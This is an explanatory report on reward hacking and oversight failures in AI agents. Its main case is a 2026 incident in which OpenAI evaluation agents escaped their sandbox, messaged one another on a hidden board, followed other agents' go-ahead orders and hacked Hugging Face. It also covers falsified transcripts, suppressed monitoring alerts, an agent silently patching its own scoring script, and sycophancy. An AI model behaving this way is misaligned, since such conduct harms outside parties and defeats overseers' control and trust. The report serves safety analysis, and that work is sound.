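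Repeated rewriting doesn't have to make reward hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent using two nested loops. AIDE² comes from Weco AI, whose researchers also built *SpecBench*.

In the inner loop, the research agent works on a task such as training a model or improving an algorithm. It sees a public score for each program it writes and keeps working until it has spent a fixed budget. It then submits one program, and the system scores that program on private data. The agent never sees the private score. Its grade is the average private score over all the tasks:

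g(a) = (1/T) Σ private score of the program that agent a submits for task t.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the current best one. The system accepts the rewrite only if the grade g goes up. An agent that only exploits the public score tends to do badly on the private data, so the system is less likely to keep its code. The fixed budget also prevents a version from getting a higher grade just by using more resources.

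Anthropic removed the labels from an automated researcher's working environment and scored its predictions remotely, but the researcher could still see its scores and continued to hack the reward. Limiting its submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agent used its submissions more carefully and found the same hacks.

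AIDE² ran for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any used for selection.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on graphics tasks that had not been used for selection and were like those in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. They counted a program as reward hacking if it appeared more than 2% faster on its own but either crashed or lost more than half of that speedup during the training of a larger model.

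| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| After five accepted rewrites | 39% |
| After all seven | 32% |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% |

The rates cover only 38 combinations of a program and a training task. The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent has three fewer cases than the human-engineered one. The drop of nine may well reflect a real change, but the difference of three could easily be luck. Some of the drop may also come from greater skill, because a lack of ability can look like reward hacking, as in *SpecBench*.

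It isn't clear which rewrites caused the improvement. One obvious possibility is that the final agent's prompts for code now include a warning that a private score will decide the result and an instruction to write solutions that generalise. Another safeguard, a penalty on candidates with unusually high scores, can't have helped directly, because it never changed which candidate the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks. The penalty survived selection anyway, which is a harmless example of how an unneeded edit can persist.

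A third change is harder to judge. On one task, the private scoring script failed completely if a single test case crashed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a welcome surprise because the system repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair was probably sensible, but the agent had altered how its own evaluation ran, even though its score was hidden from it. The patch may also have raised its grade. An auditor using Wang and colleagues' categories could reasonably flag it, and a developer would have good reason to prefer a report of the fault to a silent fix.

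The outer agent saw the private grade and used it to plan each rewrite, which made that grade part of the measured target. Grades also vary by chance between runs of the same agent. A rewrite that gets a high grade once by luck becomes the starting point for all the later ones. The outside benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement because neither loop ever used them.

Stricter rules for accepting edits would keep out more bad ones, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found that they can also discard useful alternatives. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents, so a system that rejects every flagged or weaker version may never reach its best one.

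One lineage can disprove the claim that selecting agents by score must make them hack more, but it can't show that hiding the score caused the fall in hacking. The original agent, the models, the tasks and the particular sequence of rewrites could all have contributed. Two further runs of AIDE² also improved the grade, with two and four accepted rewrites, but the hacking rates come only from the lineage with seven. To isolate the effect of hiding the score, researchers would need several runs that select on the private score and several that select on the public one, all with the same starting agent and budget.

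## The OpenAI incident of July 2026: what training had rewarded and which warnings were missed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. Agents that were stuck used this service to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its servers and copy some private data.

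METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

The agents changed the conditions of their runs by getting around the limits on network access and taking control of a service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software. METR also found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. The agents did not change their own weights, which OpenAI had already changed through training.

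The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could produce the flag for any of their tasks. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents would have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

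OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had their flags. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack an "extended, unfettered version" of reward hacking, which is right under either explanation. Hiding the scoring code had reduced hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, but in this incident, not knowing how the scorer worked gave the agents a reason to keep attacking.

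### What training had rewarded

On August 26, OpenAI published the technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary names four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI used models to review the reasoning and actions of agents in past training runs to find where these patterns came from.

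In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was supposed to work only by sending inputs to the hidden library and comparing the outputs. The agent briefly considered whether it was allowed to copy the original and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then broke into where the library was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded this too.

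The second case is harder to condemn because the agent produced the exact result it was told to produce. But a scorer that checks only the displayed time can't distinguish an agent that used a proper setting from one that took over the machine. The reward also reinforced searching for ways around the interface. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. That model was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

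OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unreliable infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Training also reinforces workarounds most strongly on faulty tasks.

This is good evidence that the habit grew during training, but weaker evidence that it caused the attack. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Testing the explanation would require training a similar model without those rewards and running the same evaluation. METR didn't examine the earlier training incidents or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account rests on OpenAI's own analysis. Still, the account agrees with the controlled experiments in which models learned to hack from faulty scorers, and OpenAI had little to gain from blaming its own training.

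### Impossible tasks and agents that didn't give up

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, since an agent that quickly solves its task has no need to ask for help. Some of the "never solved" tasks may be possible but too hard for the models so far. But ExploitGym's creators say that some tasks may have no solution, because it isn't always clear in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. An agent working on one of those had no legitimate way to succeed.

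An agent could have stopped and reported that its task seemed impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent. The company also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. A long run gives an agent more time to come across something like the board and to run out of legitimate ideas.

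Developers usually want agents to be persistent. The Claude agent in *PostTrainBench* was also persistent when it cut its training data to finish on time. But OpenAI's agents had not been rewarded for recognising that a task was broken and stopping. OpenAI now says it is expanding its use of graders that reward this.

### How the agents learned to work together

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents with a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. An agent would leave a note in some shared place, often as a reminder to itself. Another would find the note, infer that other agents were around and reply. OpenAI thinks the models had generalised from their training with the tool, which rewarded working together.

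In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

By July, agents were using the message board to do things they couldn't have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A few agents handed out work to many others. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine that had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

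Agents also followed instructions from other agents that had no authority to give them. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some other agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Hu and colleagues had shown that hacking can spread between agents through examples and plans, and in this incident it also spread through orders.

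### The warnings from May to July

The agents' unauthorised messages began nearly ten weeks before OpenAI detected the July activity. The table gives the main warnings.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left the first message, asking for a missing file | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | The messages continued, and other agents began to reply |
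| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
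| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to the service | Responders, who connected it to Hugging Face the next day | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and disclosed its role on July 21 |

The first message would have been easy to miss because it was just one odd file in a large training run. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in case another agent had it, though it thought this was unlikely to work.

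The late-May observation is harder to excuse, because people saw agents doing two things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Around the same time, agents in an unrelated research project used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but its agents had still misused other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in.

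The June 27 decision, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights, seems the most serious mistake. By then responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the message board to move through the network. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service only the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. The responders may not have known about the agents' administrator control, since OpenAI first mentions finding it on July 5.

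OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the evaluation continue. They may have thought hostile-looking activity was normal because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. If so, they needed a way to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

On July 5, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a break-in. It took the service offline, revoked the stolen credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. These were sensible steps against a human intruder. Other responders had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier, but the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled these signs.

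The rebuild also erased the message board, but not what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the message board and the internet access were available. On July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, its agents found new ways to get both. Restoring the original text in Tallam's experiment also didn't undo the whole change.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert on July 19 came from agents' separate attacks on OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face might have connected the attack to OpenAI anyway, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server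 in its own investigation.

### Why the usual safeguards were missing

OpenAI's products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI turned these filters off for ExploitGym because a blocked model would appear less capable than it was, and the company uses the results to decide what protection a model needs before release.

That reason doesn't explain every missing safeguard. OpenAI's products also have standing instructions to stay within bounds, and its coding product offers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The evaluation had neither. OpenAI was already using models to monitor the written reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Such a monitor could have run without spoiling the measurement, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't stop the agent from exploiting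 the assigned program.

The company says its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. It seems to have relied on the test environment to contain the agents, and it had little else in place to stop them once they got out.

OpenAI later tested what the missing safeguards might have done. In preliminary experiments, a product's usual harness and instructions reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

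The last claim concerns the system OpenAI had in August, after it studied the incident. The monitors available in early July might have done worse. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 people received one, investigated it correctly and let the evaluation run. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for monitoring agents and stopping their runs.

### Was the incident foreseeable?

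In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning that impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents coincided. This explanation has some merit, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular flaws that the agents found and combined, and OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

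But the same factors had already combined on May 12, when an agent that couldn't complete its task kept looking for a solution and left a message for others. Although the harm was much smaller then, it is hard to call the combination unexpected by July, given OpenAI's own timeline.

Calling a behavior "rare" is also misleading when an evaluation is this large. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if each agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, at least one probably would have. One board is enough because other agents can then find it. In July, more than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message.

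OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but its technical report says only that they "could have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to the weaker wording. It argues that even if failing to notice is understandable, nobody should dismiss agents that are messaging one another or getting onto the internet. The evidence supports "should", at least from June 27, when responders had identified both the evaluation and the message board.

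Other critics think OpenAI's diagnosis is too narrow because it concentrates on the models and the technical controls. On November 16, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

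OpenAI has published much more about its agents' decisions than about its employees' decisions. METR didn't examine how the company responded to the warnings, so there is no independent public account of why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 or why leaders didn't know about the message board on July 5. California may well be right about the culture, but the timeline alone can't prove it, because staff who didn't understand what they were seeing could have made the same decisions as staff under pressure to keep going.

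California also says that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, however, its own security tool raised the alert on July 19. That account shows better detection in July, but it also shows that people inside the company had evidence in May, when a team saw forbidden internet access.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is true, outsiders had a very incomplete picture. But to judge from the total what OpenAI could have foreseen in July, we would need to know how many of the incidents came before then.

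The state is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and its claims are still unproven. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

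This defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the events were unexpected. If every major lab has identified the challenge, a company testing unusually persistent agents had reason to prepare for it. OpenAI could reply that it expected agents to cheat but not to organise an attack on another company. That reply is fair about the scale of the events but weaker about the escape, because agents had already reached the internet in May.

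A separate lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint begins with the July attack and cites reports that several companies were investigating other incidents in which AI models had acted without human control.

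California also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October, reported by Boone, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is relevant to whether the public is still at risk, which matters because the lawsuit asks a court to change how the company works. It can't show what OpenAI should have known in July.

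## Why developers expect the general problem but miss the particular behaviour

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, researchers had been predicting for eighteen years that capable AI systems would work around barriers. They were right, but OpenAI's staff couldn't tell from such a general prediction which barrier would fail, or that one odd file in a large training run was worth worrying about.

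### The early predictions

In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system with a goal would try to improve itself, gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any goal. If developers tried to keep it from changing its own code, it would "treat any barriers as problems to solve", according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

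That fits The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit fairly well, although that agent was probably just clearing an error message. The prediction about scores has held up less well. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, predicted that almost all systems would protect their measurements of success from corruption. A robot whose goal is to win at chess gains nothing from a false count of its wins. The talk made an exception for a robot whose goal is to make the count itself as large as possible, since it could raise the count without playing. Omohundro's solution was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. But reinforcement learning has to convert events in the world into a number before it can train on them, so today's training is closer to the exception.

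*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came much closer to describing later events. It pointed out that a reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, so an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex, and warned that it can often go undetected inside a larger system. They also doubted that developers could list every kind of damage an agent might do. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, now runs Anthropic, so ignorance of the general problem can't explain what Anthropic has missed.

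Two years later, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by letting the highest scorers reproduce. In one, a system for repairing faulty programs scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring function gave every candidate full marks.

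In another case, a researcher bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. The researcher then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, but they were tall poles that fell over and swung their feet into the air.

### What was left to foresee

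The researcher who changed the jumping score knew that creatures would exploit a bad score, having just watched them do it, but the new score was also bad. The forecast that agents will exploit flaws in their scores is correct, but it doesn't specify which flaw they will exploit, how soon, or what else the model will learn from doing so. A developer needs some of those details to decide what to test.

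Once people know that a behaviour occurred, they also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues warn their readers about this hindsight bias. Avoiding it requires asking people what they expect before they know the result.

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, as they report in *Emergent Misalignment*. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions and even advocated enslaving humans. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to the announcement quoted by Boing Boing (2025). Once the results were public, a number of people said they had expected them all along, according to *On Emergent Misalignment*.

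Owain Evans, a member of the team, told 80,000 Hours that this was a "little survey" and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The survey is good evidence that this particular effect wasn't obvious. But the announcement gave no figures, so the survey can't show how well researchers predict the effects of training in general.

Direct tests of such predictions seem scarce. Some methods forecast how well a model will perform after training. *TuneAhead*, for example, does this for fine-tuning, using the data and a short trial run. Such a forecast could help a developer avoid a failed run but wouldn't warn that a successful run will also teach the model to cheat. Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues write in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* that there is no general approach even for detecting unintended side effects after fine-tuning. At least two recent studies try to predict reward hacking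 before training starts, and their results help assess the usual explanations for why developers miss it.

### Developers list known shortcuts while agents search for others

Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to rule them out. The people who wrote the program-repair tests presumably had human programmers in mind, who wouldn't fix a program by deleting the answers. The evolutionary search tried variations and kept whatever scored well, however ridiculous it would seem to a person.

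This explains surprises like the deleted files, but not why developers also miss shortcuts already on their list. One reason is that they can't tell from the list which shortcut a model will find first.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether this can be predicted. A small language model learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with another model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept short pieces of text that contain no solution, and the study covered 14 known kinds. Its prediction rests on a quantity called exposure:

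exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is how often the model produces the shortcut before training, and a is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training will initially reward the shortcut. In the invented example below, each step has 256 answers.

| Shortcut | Share of answers that use it | Share of those that the judge accepts | Exposure |
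|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |

A developer who tests only the judge will worry about shortcut A, but the model will probably learn B first.

A shortcut took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first shortcut to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. For ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and got nine right. They also found that shortcuts took hold only on hard problems, where a successful exploit has few honest successes to compete with.

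The judge's errors alone predict which shortcuts take hold better than these counts suggest. Given a random pair of shortcuts, one that took hold and one that didn't, exposure ranks the one that took hold higher 97.4% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate does so 93.7% of the time. So a developer who tests only the judge will have a fairly good idea of which shortcuts might take hold, but a much poorer idea of which will do so first.

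The experiment was also artificial, because the researchers first had to train the model to use the shortcuts more often. Left alone, it used one of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for any to take hold in a run of this length. Exposure also predicts only the first shortcut to take hold, and in several runs another replaced it later. Somebody also has to know about a shortcut before they can measure its exposure, so the method would help with the known part of the problem, where the failure is one of measurement, but not with the deleted files.

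### A rising score looks like success

Developers expect the score to rise during training, so a higher score gives them little reason to investigate. After the scores had improved greatly, the researcher who bred the jumping creatures watched them and discovered the toppling poles.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to hack its rewards. The company didn't detect this until late in training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

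A good result on a separate check can also mislead developers. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a further-trained version of it. The further-trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), so a developer would naturally choose it, but it also accepted some worthless answers much more often. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

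However, a score that rises too fast can make people suspicious. The researchers in the program-repair project investigated because perfect scores appeared so suddenly, and found the deleted files. So this explanation works best for cheating that raises the score about as fast as honest progress would. It is also hard to accept as an excuse, because logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward is a well-known precaution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", tells developers to do this.

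### Behaviour changes as training continues

A developer who finds almost no cheating early in training can't safely conclude that it won't become a problem for some time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) drew on 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems that had one of two known loopholes, and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of each run's attempts. Models that hacked more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner, and the timing varied a lot even between repeated runs with the same settings.

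The researchers then built a simulator to predict when hacking might take over. For each training problem, it tracks the probability that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It repeatedly draws simulated attempts and updates these probabilities as training would. The updates include effects between problems, since a successful hack on one can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns these effects from a few real runs. Running it many times gives a range of possible dates.

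In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the results of eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs of a new setup to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, because five runs give only a noisy estimate of the typical run. The simulator also ranked the setups by risk fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order.

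Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four orders in which to present the same problems. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these than with four more ordinary orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives. Making more attempts at each problem also tended to speed up its onset.

Lyu and colleagues found that a shortcut's initial exposure predicted its timing well, which seems to conflict with the finding that the initial hacking rate does not. The results probably differ partly because Lyu and colleagues kept most training settings fixed, while Deng and colleagues varied them. A starting rate is more informative when everything else stays the same, which is rarely the case in a company.

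Further training can also change a model's behaviour after it has learned its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models at successive points while they learned to write insecure code, and found that they mastered the task before they became broadly misaligned. A developer who tested a model as soon as it had mastered the task, then kept training it, would have a clean result that might not hold for the final model. With GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

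Misbehaviour can still appear late in training, after a model has passed earlier tests, so developers should repeat those tests as training continues. Anthropic caught a late change in February 2026, when its Mythos Preview model started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its work, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. The simulator has a more basic limitation. It needs earlier runs in which somebody has already recognised the hack, so it can predict when a known kind of cheating will take over but can't discover a new kind.

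### Signals split between teams

Information about an agent is often spread across several groups, and none of them sees enough to be alarmed. In July 2026, the people at OpenAI repairing a hijacked software service didn't know about the message board that colleagues had found in June.

The split can also be between organisations. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection. Anthropic writes that it had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

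Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that it found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts in that search, and found a fourth case in August. The fourth case dated from January, so for months the company had evidence of a serious failure in records it could have read at any time.

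This explanation is plausible for large companies, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from their own accounts. It is easier for a company to admit that information didn't reach the right people than that those people ignored it.

### Competition and deadlines

Stopping a run visibly delays the work, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. If, say, 1 warning in 20 is serious, a team that always carries on will be right 19 times out of 20 and will finish more work than a cautious team. Its members may come to see warnings as a nuisance. A deadline or a competitor makes delays matter more and so worsens the problem, but it can arise without either.

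The best evidence on speed comes from Anthropic, which by spring 2026 was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use.

That shows that production outpaced checking, but not that a competitor or a launch date was the reason. Anthropic says that companies in general need protection against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". California makes a stronger allegation about OpenAI's priorities, which remains unproven. A company has little incentive to publish a document showing that it ignored a warning to meet a deadline, so we can infer little from the lack of direct evidence. But pressure clearly doesn't determine every decision, since Anthropic accepted a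 month's freeze.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. GPT-4o was a chat assistant, not a research agent, and it didn't modify itself, but the case is useful because OpenAI explained in unusual detail what its staff knew and why they released the update anyway.

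OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings can be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

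Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The company had therefore added a reward for pleasing users and then checked the result partly by whether it pleased them, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to pass.

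The expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, were less happy. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it and none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

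The update had good test results, but a few experts had a vague sense that something was wrong, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. The company released it, citing the positive signals from users, and now says that this was the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

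The misleading score explains much of this, and the other explanations fit less well. Sycophancy was a known risk, so developers had already imagined this shortcut. The research on related problems was cut off from the launch process, but the people making the decision had both the test results and the testers' doubts. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, so it gives no evidence that either one rushed the launch.

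It's harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given its testers' unease, because it doesn't report how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about most launches, blocking every one would have been impractical. But OpenAI could still have asked them what felt wrong, written some prompts to test for it and delayed the launch by a few days.

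### What was unpredictable, unchecked or ignored

People say a company "missed" a problem whether nobody could have predicted it, somebody could have but didn't check, or staff saw it and carried on. These cases need different remedies, so they are worth separating, even if some belong in more than one group.

Probably nobody could have confidently predicted the emergent misalignment of early 2025 or the particular software flaws that OpenAI's agents found in 2026. Developers can only limit the damage from such surprises and notice them quickly. However, surprises don't stay unpredictable for long. Once Betley and colleagues had published, anyone training a model on a narrow task had a reason to test it on unrelated questions. In a later article, which appears in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Agenda*, the team calls for a science that can predict when and why training will cause misbehaviour.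 For now, developers mostly learn this from individual published failures.

The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were closer to predictable, but the company had not checked for them. It had already reported milder forms of the two faults it later blamed: explaining away inconvenient evidence and being willing to cause harm to finish a task. It had never, however, tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

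Anthropic built such a test afterwards. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At 80%, five attempts would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Anthropic's difficulty was thinking of the test, since running it would have been easy.

Impossible tasks were an obvious condition to include, because earlier research had shown that models cheat more on them. Even so, hindsight may make the failure look easier to find than it was. If a test environment can vary in 20 ways, there are 190 pairs of conditions and 1,140 sets of three, and nobody can try them all. The replication also copied the circumstances of a known failure, so a test designed beforehand might have found much less. The sycophantic update is a clearer case, because catching it needed a test for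 only one fault, which OpenAI already knew about.

In some cases people saw warnings and didn't act on them, and better prediction wouldn't have helped with those. OpenAI's testers felt something was wrong with GPT-4o, and its responders knew about the message board in June 2026. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

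A later experiment showed why those dismissals mattered. Anthropic trained a model without its usual protections on 80 real training tasks that the company knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and attacked outside systems. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many flags its reviewers dismissed correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were careless or received so many false alarms that a real problem was easy to dismiss.

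## Tests that can reveal the behaviour before a long run

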